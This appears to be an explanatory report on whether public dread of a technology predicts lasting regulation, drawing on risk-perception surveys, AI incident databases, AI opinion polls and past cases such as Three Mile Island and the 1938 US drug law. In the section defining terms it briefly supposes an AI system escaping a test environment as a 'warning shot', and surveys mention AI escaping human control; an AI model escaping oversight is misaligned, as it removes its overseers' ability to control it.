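# Public Dread and AI Regulation: What Risk Psychology and Europe's GMO History Suggest

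## What the question is and what the terms mean

Researchers who study risk use the word *dread* for the perception that a danger is uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people who never agreed to it. Nuclear power is the standard example. Since the 1970s psychologists have asked why people want stricter rules for some dangers than the number of deaths would suggest, and dread is a large part of their answer. Artificial intelligence has revived the subject. Some campaigners expect, and some companies fear, that one frightening AI accident will bring lasting restrictions. People who speak publicly about AI safety need some idea of whether dread predicts such restrictions, and whether the restrictions would reduce real harm, before they decide how much alarm to raise.

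On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The commission had approved construction of a nuclear plant in 1978 but did not approve another until February 2012. The CBS News article *Nuclear regulators OK 1st new plant since '78* reported that the accident had nearly halted new reactor orders.

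Most AI incidents on record have not led to new rules. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database filled automatically from news reports, which listed about 19,565 events in early December 2026. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to label the reported responses in 9,705 entries from three such databases. They found some action by a regulator or government in 1,209 of the 7,027 OECD entries and in 251 of 1,478 from another database, about 17% of each. That label covers investigations and fines as well as new regulations, so the share that led to a rule is smaller.

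Popchanovska and colleagues worked from one news article per entry, usually the earliest, so their figures would miss a law passed two years later. Many incidents are also too slight for anyone to want a law. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a summary of 148 additions to the AI Incident Database, lists a college system that skipped graduates' names at a ceremony alongside a deadly US strike on an Iranian school in which AI targeting reportedly played a part. Atherton also warns that the counts partly reflect what the editors looked for. The contrast with Three Mile Island is real, but people remember that accident because so much followed it, while the databases take in nearly everything, so a fair test has to include frightening accidents that changed nothing.

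### From an event to a lasting rule

Several steps lie between an accident and a law that is still in force years later. People may see the accident as a freak mishap or as proof that the technology is out of hand. Enough of them have to demand rules, a legislature or regulator has to adopt one, and the rule has to survive lawsuits, lobbying and changes of government. Dread mainly affects how people see the accident and how hard they press for rules, so public terror alone is not enough to predict a ban.

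The sequence can stop at any step. Many failures never reach the public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had discovered 95% of them. The true share is probably lower, since faults that a company catches and quietly fixes seldom enter a database. People may also hear of an event without asking for a rule. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and compensation is often all that people want.

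Public demand for regulation can also fail to change policy. Some scientists and officials suspect that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which gave campaigners against risky virus research a possible example that killed millions of people. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of past events that the research group AI Impacts compiled for comparison with AI, records some efforts to ban such research but no significant change in policy by then. Restrictions that governments adopt may not last either. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some, while Germany decided to close its own permanently.

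Not everything that follows an event is caused by it. AI Impacts notes that before Three Mile Island, US nuclear regulation was already tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned plants. Some of the long gap in approvals would probably have happened without the accident.

### The terms

A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm. A tank of chlorine beside a town is a hazard even if it never leaks. *Risk*, in the technical sense, is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If the tank has a one in a thousand chance each year of a leak that would kill fifty people, the risk is 0.05 expected deaths a year. A public staircase on which one person dies every twenty years carries the same risk, but hardly anyone would protest against it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain this kind of difference, in which events that experts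 rate as minor can have severe effects on society and the economy.

The OECD uses "hazard" differently, to mean an event in which AI could plausibly lead to harm that has not yet happened. On 2 December 2026 the OECD listed Elon Musk's interviews warning of human extinction as a hazard in its monitor. A risk researcher would not call the interviews a hazard, but might use the term for the AI systems Musk was talking about.

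Psychologists measure dread using the *psychometric paradigm*, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few factors behind the ratings. *Dread* is the factor that combines ratings of how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed a hazard seems. A nuclear plant scores high because its neighbours cannot control it and one failure might kill many of them, while a bicycle scores low. *Unknown risk* combines ratings of how new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science a hazard seems, as when people worry that a new food additive will make them ill in thirty years. Dread in this sense is a pattern in people's judgements, so someone can rate reactors as dreadful while feeling calm.

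*Signal value* is how far people take an accident as a sign of worse to come, apart from the harm it did. A small leak at a new kind of chemical plant may have more signal value than a bus crash that kills twenty. In slides from Decision Research, the institute where he worked, the psychologist Paul Slovic gives the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as examples, and treats signal value as what determines news coverage and long-run cost to the industry. Explaining an uproar by the accident's high signal value is circular unless someone measured the signal value separately from the uproar.

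A *salient incident* is a single event that draws wide news coverage and is blamed on a technology. In 2023, for example, AI-made nude images of pupils reportedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, and newspapers as far away as Britain covered the story.

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk credible to the public or to governments. For example, an AI system's escape from a test environment would be a warning shot if it did little damage but led ministers to conclude that a later system could do far worse. AI Impacts quotes a stricter definition, under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern. No AI incident so far meets the stricter definition.

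A *lasting restriction* is a binding limit on developing, selling or using a technology that is still in force after five years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a clear example. A newer restriction, such as a rule from 2025, counts provisionally if it is in force now.

### What does not count as a rule

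After an accident, politicians, officials and companies take many steps that look like regulation but bind nobody for long. Congress held hearings after news broke in 1964 that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent, but the hearings produced testimony and did not require any hospital to do anything. Legislators also propose bills, most of which never become law.

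A temporary order is binding, but only for a limited time. After a data breach at ChatGPT in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring.

Companies' own decisions are the easiest to mistake for rules, because they can be just as visible. In 2020 several technology firms announced that they would stop selling face recognition to police, but each remained free to resume sales. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents they studied, mostly after the harm and under outside pressure. The figure is rough because they searched the reports for words like "shutdown". Even taken at face value, it measures how often AI products are withdrawn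 and is weak evidence of how often anyone is forbidden to bring them back.

A *de facto moratorium* occurs when officials or states decline to act on applications, so that approvals stop although no law declares a ban. AI Impacts describes the European Union's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops this way. Such a moratorium can last for decades, partly because there is no ban to repeal. The halt in US reactor orders was different because customers had stopped seeking new reactors. The lasting restrictions that followed Three Mile Island are the safety requirements the NRC imposed on plants already running.

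### Seven conditions that might predict a restriction

Dread is only one candidate. The other six either compete with it or help it along.

1. High dread: people see the hazard as uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, so an accident frightens them more than its toll would.
2. Blame clearly traced to the technology, and not to a careless operator or bad luck.
3. Trust in regulators already damaged, so that official reassurance falls flat.
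4. Little visible public benefit, so that few voters would miss the product.
5. A drafted rule ready, which lets politicians act before attention moves on.
6. Organised advocates facing a weak or divided industry.
7. Decision rules that make a restriction hard to undo, such as a requirement for a large majority to lift it.

Dread and blame shape how people see an event and what they ask for. A ready draft and an organised lobby help turn those demands into law. Decision rules matter most afterwards, when opponents try to get the law repealed. If that is right, a factor that predicts outrage well could be a poor predictor of which laws are still in force ten years later.

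Blaming a technology should also be distinguished from blaming a company. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. In 9.4% of them, nobody knew who had built the system or who had used it. Most of these involved deepfakes, meaning AI-made fake images, video or voices. Such cases made up 29% of the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a public response, and they showed the strongest demand for legislation. That is only about 14 cases, but it suggests that people can firmly blame a technology when there is no company to accuse, and perhaps turn to lawmakers for that reason.

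Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and there are far fewer well-documented accidents than that. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a dreaded industry attracts organised opponents, who write draft rules. The most informative cases are therefore those where dread was high but no rule followed, or where a rule passed although hardly anyone had been afraid.

### Whether a rule fits the harm

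Arguments about fear and regulation usually turn on whether the danger was real or imagined. That is too coarse, because a fear can be well founded while the rule it produces aims at something else. Mad cow disease was real: cattle caught it from feed made with meat-and-bone meal, and people died of the human form. AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's restrictions on GM crops, while rating its relevance to those crops as low. People had good reason to be afraid, and keeping GM maize out of the fields made no one's beef safer. (The same list credits the same rise in opposition to Dolly the cloned sheep, so it cannot settle how much either event contributed.)

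This report distinguishes four kinds of *fit* between a rule and harm. A rule may address a real hazard, as when the US Congress passed a law phasing in double hulls for tankers after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. It may respond to a real hazard but regulate something else, as when mad cow disease helped prompt rules on GM crops. It may address a hazard the evidence does not support, as would a town's ban on mobile-phone masts near schools to prevent cancer, since researchers have not established that the masts cause it. Or it may answer a concern that is not about physical harm. When an advertiser used a deepfake of Tom Hanks, the actor spoke of making people's faces and voices their legal property. The fact that such a law would save no lives is not an argument against it.

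Which kind a rule belongs to depends on the evidence available when we judge it, and one statute can contain several kinds. A rule's fit also doesn't predict how long it will last, since a badly aimed rule may stay in force for decades while a well-aimed one may be repealed after the next election.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method follows the whole path from event to lasting rule. Surveys can measure how people rate hazards and whether those who dread a technology want it regulated more, but not whether legislatures act on those wishes. Comparisons of accidents across industries do cover the resulting laws, but they rely on small numbers of cases and are biased toward famous ones; AI Impacts says that it did not read all its sources thoroughly. A single long history, such as that of GM crops in Europe, lets a historian check the order of events and see who pushed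 for what, though Europe in the 1990s may have been unusual. Recent AI incidents concern the technology in question and include the many cases where nothing happened, but researchers learn of them through the news, and few are old enough for a five-year test. Experiments are the best way to learn whether a frightening message changes opinions, but they usually measure only what participants tell the researcher, not how parliaments vote.

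## Surveys that rate hazards, from nuclear power to AI

In the 1970s, engineers usually estimated how much danger the public would accept from the risks it already tolerated, such as those of cars or coal mines. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming and food colouring. They described the group as generally liberal and environmentally minded, so it does not represent the American public.

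Some participants rated the risk of dying from each item, giving the safest a 10 and scoring the rest relative to it, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others rated benefit to society in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item should be. Under the instructions, an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation". Everyone also rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales.

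In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 to rate the same list on the same nine scales. The participants' average ratings for four of the items show what the data look like.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Food colouring | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
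| Immediate to delayed harm | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Calmly accepted to dreaded | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

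People rate nuclear power and bicycles as opposites on almost every line. Commercial aviation gets similar ratings to nuclear power on the last three lines, but people regard flying as old, voluntary and well understood. Food colouring frightens hardly anyone, but people think that those who eat it do not know its risks and that any harm would appear late.

### From nine scales to two factors

To build a map from such ratings, researchers first average each hazard's ratings on each scale. They then check which scales rise and fall together across hazards. In the 2013 data, hazards whose risks were unfamiliar to the people exposed also tended to be poorly known to science (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match), and hazards that people dreaded tended to be ones they thought fatal (0.75). Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses these correlations to replace many scales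 with a few combined ones.

An invented example with three hazards and four scales shows the idea. On every scale here, 7 is the worrying end.

| | Uncontrollable | Catastrophic | New | Unobservable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical works | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| New sweetener | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Ladder | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across the three hazards, ratings for "uncontrollable" and "catastrophic" are strongly correlated (0.98), as are those for "new" and "unobservable" (0.94). Correlations between the two pairs are weak, from −0.33 to 0.19, so the four columns contain roughly two columns' worth of information. A hazard's score on each pair is the mean of its two ratings after subtracting the column average, which is 4 for every column. The chemical works scores (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 on the first pair and (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5 on the second. The sweetener scores −1 and 2.5, and the ladder −1.5 and −2.

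Those six numbers are enough to draw a map, with the chemical works far to the right, the sweetener near the top and the ladder at the bottom left. Real factor analysis needs many more hazards. It also derives the groupings from the ratings and gives more weight to the scales that correlate most strongly with a factor. Researchers then look at which scales went together and choose the names, deciding that one group is about dread and the other about the unknown.

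The ratings that make up each factor vary somewhat between studies. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues found that risks rated as involuntary also tended to be rated as new, delayed and poorly understood, and these ratings formed the unknown factor. In later studies the dread factor also included lack of control and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The dread factor is therefore fairly stable, but exactly which ratings it includes depends on the hazards and scales a researcher chooses.

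*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), an article in *Science*, extended the exercise to 81 hazards, and its map became the standard picture of the field. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored very high on dread. DNA technology was near the top of the unknown axis, years before GM food went on sale. Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people judged it and the more they wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Position on the unknown axis mattered much less. Experts' judgements were barely related to dread and stayed close to the number of deaths a year.

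The claim that dread drives demand for rules comes from this survey research. The claim is based on average ratings of 81 hazards, and on how much regulation people said they wanted in a questionnaire.

### Measuring signal value before an accident

Slovic and his colleagues also tried to measure the signal value of accidents. For 30 of the hazards, people rated how far an accident would serve as a warning to society by giving new information about the chance of similar or worse accidents. Hazards that were both dreaded and unknown got the highest ratings.

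Researchers can collect these ratings before an accident happens, so they don't have to infer them from the public reaction afterward. They could ask people today to rate a dozen kinds of AI failure, then check in ten years which kinds caused the trouble people expected. The 1987 work did not compare its ratings with later events. Its respondents were predicting society's reaction, and people who dread reactors will naturally expect a reactor accident to alarm everyone else. The match between signal ratings and position on the map is therefore partly a match between two opinions held by similar people.

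### What changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the 30 items ranked in much the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The ratings still reduced to two factors, dread and uncertainty. Dread now had more influence on perceived risk, and whether a risk was voluntary and controllable mattered more to the dread factor. The results were quite stable, given that the original respondents were activists and their husbands in one state and the new ones were online workers from across the country.

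People had come to see the 30 risks as older, better understood and easier to control, but also as more catastrophic. Ratings for handguns and for private flying each moved about two points towards "kills many at once". Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that recent news caused these shifts. In the month before the survey, an airliner crashed short of the runway in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida left seven people dead. If they are right, a hazard's position on the map depends partly on recent accidents, so predicting the reaction to an accident requires ratings from before it.

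In 1978, people wanted the largest cuts in the risks they rated highest, with a correlation of 0.75 in one half of the sample and 0.66 in the other. This link did not reappear in 2013, when the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from zero with only 30 items. The 2013 respondents rated handguns the riskiest item and nuclear power second. On average, they wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer but were content with handguns as they were. The share of all judgements classed as "too risky" fell from about half in 1978 to about a quarter in 2013.

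One explanation is that the rules had worked. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that the share of Americans who smoke had dropped from 34% to 19% and that the firearm death rate had fallen by about a third since 1975, so people may have felt that enough was already being done. If so, the questionnaire is a poor guide to how people felt before the rules came in. But the 2013 answers are also odd, since respondents on average wanted both police work and skiing made about ten times safer and smoking left as it was. Participants in a trial run had found this part of the survey taxing, and 75 people is a small sample. The failed repeat is a reason to be less sure of the 1978 link, but it is too weak a result to overturn it.

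### Liking, risk and benefit

The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported this in 1994, and researchers have since found the same pattern for many technologies. If people were weighing facts, one might expect the opposite, since a society has little reason to keep a dangerous technology unless it is useful. Slovic's group attributed the pattern to the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by how much they like or dislike it in general. In one of the group's experiments, people who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing new about the risk.

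Neither the 1978 study nor its repeat found the pattern. Across the 30 items in 2013, average benefit accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in average risk. The heuristic concerns how one person judges both risk and benefit. It did not show up because one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so no single person's fondness for swimming, for example, could influence both ratings.

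If it is right, high dread and little visible benefit, two of the seven conditions that might predict a restriction, are partly the same condition. An accident that makes people fear a product would also make them value it less, and people would fear a product somewhat less if they found it useful in daily life.

### What averaging hides

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and the best-known critic of the psychometric paradigm, argued that its close fit to the data comes largely from averaging across people, and that dread explains far less of any one person's risk ratings. An invented example shows how dread can explain average ratings well but individual ratings poorly. Four people rate the risk of three hazards from 1 to 7.

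| | Average dread | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Train | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The "average dread" column accounts for 100% of the variation in the "average risk" column, but dread explains only 53% of the variation in the twelve individual risk ratings. The averages leave out disagreement between people, such as Ben's view that trains are twice as risky as nuclear plants. The squared distances of the individual ratings from their overall mean of 4 add up to 60, of which differences between the hazards account for 32 and disagreement between people for 28. Dread explains only the differences between the hazards, or 32 out of 60.

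Larger samples widen the gap, because averaging over a number of people divides the variation due to personal disagreement by that number. Suppose dread accounts for one part in five of the variation in individual ratings, or 20%, and personal disagreement accounts for the other four. Averaging over 100 people shrinks those four parts to 0.04, so dread explains 1 ÷ 1.04, or 96%, of the variation in the averages, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

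Sjöberg also suspected that dread may result from judging something risky, in which case it cannot explain the judgement. Anyone who already thinks a reactor could kill thousands will report a bad feeling about it, and the survey does not show whether the feeling or the judgement came first.

Defenders of the method reply that they set out to explain differences between hazards. Why nuclear power alarms a country more than X-rays do is a question about averages, and for that purpose differences between individuals are noise. Legislatures also deal with the public as a whole. This is a fair defence of the map as a description of hazards, and hazards are the right unit for asking which accidents lead to laws. But it does not justify using the map to predict what individuals fear. A speaker who assumes an audience fears AI because AI scores high on dread may find that half the room does not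 fear it at all. Treating hazards as the unit also means that the 1978 study has only 30 data points, however many people it surveyed, and that its fit depends on which 30 hazards the researchers happened to list.

### AI enters the surveys

AI was not among the original 30 items, but by 2020 researchers had begun to build separate instruments for it. Kimon Kieslich and colleagues in Germany published a scale for how threatening people find AI that recognises, predicts, recommends or decides, and tested it on AI used in lending, recruitment and medicine. In 2021 Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward reported that more conservative people trusted AI less, apparently because they saw it as riskier. Both studies came before ChatGPT, when most respondents had little experience of anything they recognised as AI.

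*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, is the largest attempt to apply the psychometric approach to AI. The researchers surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of these on how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

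The average statement scored +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Respondents saw the most risk in AI that criminals misuse (+68), AI that supervises private life (+67) and AI that determines warfare (+66), and the least in AI with a sense of humour (−23). The same respondents regarded some uses as menacing and others as harmless, so it would be misleading to describe a single public attitude to AI.

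Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared these answers with those of 119 academics who work on AI. The experts saw less risk (+19) and more benefit (+15) than the public, though their overall verdict was still slightly negative (−4). The public rated AI destroying humanity and AI escaping human control as more likely than the experts did. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and public email addresses, most of the 119 lived in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI, so the sample is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

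In the public's overall verdicts, perceived benefit weighed about twice as much as perceived risk. Each extra point of benefit went with a verdict 0.70 points higher, and each extra point of risk with one 0.36 points lower. Among the experts the weights were 0.62 and 0.20, so benefit weighed about three times as much. The Aachen group did not ask about demands for regulation, but if the same holds there, whether people find AI useful may matter more than whether it frightens them.

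The German data also show Sjöberg's point. When Brauner and colleagues averaged over people and compared the 71 statements, risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the differences in value. When they averaged over statements and compared the 1,100 people, the figure fell to 82%. Even 82% is inflated, because it rests on each person's average over 15 statements and not on single judgements. The drop is modest partly because the questions overlap, since calling a development useful is close to calling it positive. The survey did not measure dread, so these figures don't show how much dread explains. Brauner and colleagues credit the psychometric tradition, but they used one question about personal risk where Fischhoff and colleagues used nine scales. Brauner and colleagues did not ask whether a risk was voluntary, controllable or liable to kill many people at once.

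In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China to each rate 15 statements from the same set of 71. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (+4 against +18), saw more benefit (+22 against +7) and judged AI more positively overall (+20 against −12). They also gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, 0.46 and 0.48, while the Germans again gave more weight to benefit, 0.34 against 0.72. The German weights are close to those from the sample of 1,100, which supports them, but there is no such check on the Chinese weights. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and one graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family in China. Only about a dozen people in each country rated any given statement, which is how one item, AI misused by criminals, could reach a perfect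 risk score of 100 among the Chinese participants.

### Who wants AI regulated

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked directly whether AI requires regulation. In December 2025 a survey company questioned 14,239 people for them in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale where 7 is strong agreement. China's average was the highest at 5.6 and India's the lowest at 4.8.

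Each person then saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, left the drafting to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers set these features at random, so if proposals with a certain feature won more often, the feature was the reason. Proposals aimed at safety won about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The gaps between government and company rules and between international and national rules were each about a quarter of that size. People in all seven countries leaned towards safety, although in China the difference was small enough to be chance.

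Two of Lundgren and Tallberg's other questions resemble the old scales. They asked whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to society, and how predictable its consequences are. People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to want it regulated and preferred safety over innovation more strongly. People who found its consequences unpredictable, or who expected to suffer from it themselves, also preferred safety more strongly. Unpredictability is closer to unknown risk than to dread, and answers to a general question about risk could reflect either factor, or simple dislike. This part of the study was not experimental, so the direction of cause and effect is unclear.

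Left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms had no significant relation to support for regulation. The ideology result is in some tension with Castelo and Ward's finding about conservatives, though trusting AI and wanting it regulated are different attitudes. The trust results don't support the idea that damaged trust in regulators increases demand for restrictions, at least in ordinary times. Trust may matter more after an accident, when officials are telling people not to worry.

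Education, income and occupation did matter for what people wanted from the rules. Respondents who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured safety over innovation by about 8.5 points less than people with none of the three. Lundgren and Tallberg found this in an exploratory analysis that they had not planned beforehand. If it holds, the people most likely to draft laws care less about safety than the people most likely to be asked in a poll. (About 39% of respondents failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.)

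Only one of these AI studies measures anything close to the core of dread and compares it with support for legal limits. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses telephone interviews with 1,506 people that a polling firm conducted for the German government in June 2023. About 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30% somewhat agreed. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

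Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between survey answers in which the probability of each answer depends only on the answers whose arrows point to it. A program tried many arrangements and kept the arrows that best fitted the data, within limits the researchers set (for example, no arrow could run from an opinion to a person's age). Arrows ran from fear of losing control to views on whether the EU's planned AI rules were strict enough, and from those views to support for legal requirements. The arrows show which answers predict others but do not prove that one causes another.

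Fear made a large difference along the first of those arrows. Of those who strongly feared losing control, 48% thought the EU rules too lax, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed that AI would become uncontrollable. Almost none of that effect remained along the second arrow, and fear of losing control accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Multiplying through the network's published probabilities gives support for legal requirements of about 91% among the most fearful and about 88% among the least fearful.

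Fear likely affected how strict people wanted the rules to be, more than whether they wanted rules, because 90% already did. However, 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU regulation whose strictness they were judging, so their answers probably reflect a mood about AI more than a view of the law. Still, the result suggests that public alarm would do more to toughen a rule already under discussion than to create demand for one, which fits the idea that having a draft ready matters.

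### No shared map, and no laws on it

None of these studies places AI on the same map as nuclear power and GM food. The 2013 repeat kept the 1978 list, which does not include AI, and the Aachen surveys compare AI statements only with one another. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people respond to AI as they do to nuclear energy, but they base this on other research into nuclear opinion and did not measure the two together. The published scores cannot be compared directly either, because +35 for personal risk on one questionnaire and 5.3 for dread on another have no common unit. It is therefore a guess that the public sees AI as it sees nuclear power, or as it sees GM crops, though GM crops seem a better match if people find AI strange more than terrifying.

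Researchers could easily make a shared map by adding a few AI systems and GM food to the old list and having the same people rate everything on the nine scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber paid their 83 recruits $3 each for about 90 minutes' work, or roughly $250 in total. Choosing which AI systems to add would be harder. A single entry called "AI" would average together comic chatbots and autonomous weapons, and the result would describe neither. With separate entries for a medical diagnosis system, a chatbot and an AI agent with access to computer networks, researchers would learn more about which kind of accident people are primed to take as a warning.

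Even a good map of hazards would show only people's attitudes, and strong public support for rules doesn't necessarily lead to them. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents averaged 5.4 out of 7 on the need to regulate AI and preferred safety to innovation more strongly than people in most of the other countries. Yet when the researchers compared governments' policies with the survey answers, they judged the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation by companies, the furthest from public preferences, including those of Americans.

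## Accidents in other industries and the laws that followed

Strong public support for AI regulation has not produced strict rules in the United States, but Congress has often acted after a disaster. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The law did not require the company to test the mixture before selling it. In June 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

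Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the term "tragedy narrative" for explanations in which a dramatic event reveals the harm an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond with a rule. Capture theory, a competing explanation, holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them.

A senator introduced the original bill for the 1938 Act in June 1933, and Congress took five years to pass the law. David Cavers, who helped draft that bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939) that there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The fight was over how much the food, drug and cosmetics trades could strip out of the bill. They were well placed to do this because nearly every congressional district had a manufacturer, a druggist or a newspaper that depended on their advertising. According to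 Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled.

The deaths got the bill moving and changed what was in it. The 1933 draft had kept the existing system, in which officials prosecuted the makers of bad products after sale. Cavers later doubted that Congress would have accepted anything as ambitious as a general licensing system. After the deaths, Congress accepted a check before sale, at least for new drugs.

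Cavers also gives reason to doubt the narrative's account of public protest. In five years the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the Food and Drug Administration to ask about the bill's progress. Most Americans had presumably heard about the poisonings, but few were following the legislation, so the deaths may have mainly influenced legislators who already had a bill before them.

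### Windows, focusing events and cascades

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. Experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power wants it. A law becomes possible when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood coincide, and Kingdon called that brief period a *policy window*. Somebody also has to be ready to push the proposal through before attention moves on. The 1938 Act fits this account closely. But the theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because a window is easiest to identify after a law has passed.

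Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, concentrated on the events themselves. His book *After Disaster* (1997) defines a *focusing event* as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, that strikes a particular place or group, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. An industry that usually controls information about its own failures therefore has no time to prepare its account. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the 1970s. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against the final text. Nobody could dispute where the oil had come from, and environmental groups already knew what they wanted. Birkland found that hurricanes, which had no comparable group of advocates, changed national policy less, although they kill more people than oil spills do.

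The social amplification of risk, a framework that Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how an event leads to demands for regulation. Journalists, scientists, agencies and campaigners each select some of the information about the event, add their own emphasis and pass it on. People respond to what reaches them by avoiding the product, suing or calling for regulation, and the costs spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised only pregnant women and young children close to the plant to leave, but about 140,000 people left their homes amid heavy news coverage and conflicting official statements. The process can also keep public concern low, as it has with radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes thousands of lung cancers.

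*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes in more detail how public concern is amplified. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Someone who knows little about a danger will also reasonably take a neighbour's worry as evidence. Others keep their doubts to themselves because doubt has become unpopular. Each expression of concern makes the danger easier to call to mind and harder to question, which leads to more concern. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such a cascade *availability entrepreneurs*, a group that includes companies and officials as well as activists.

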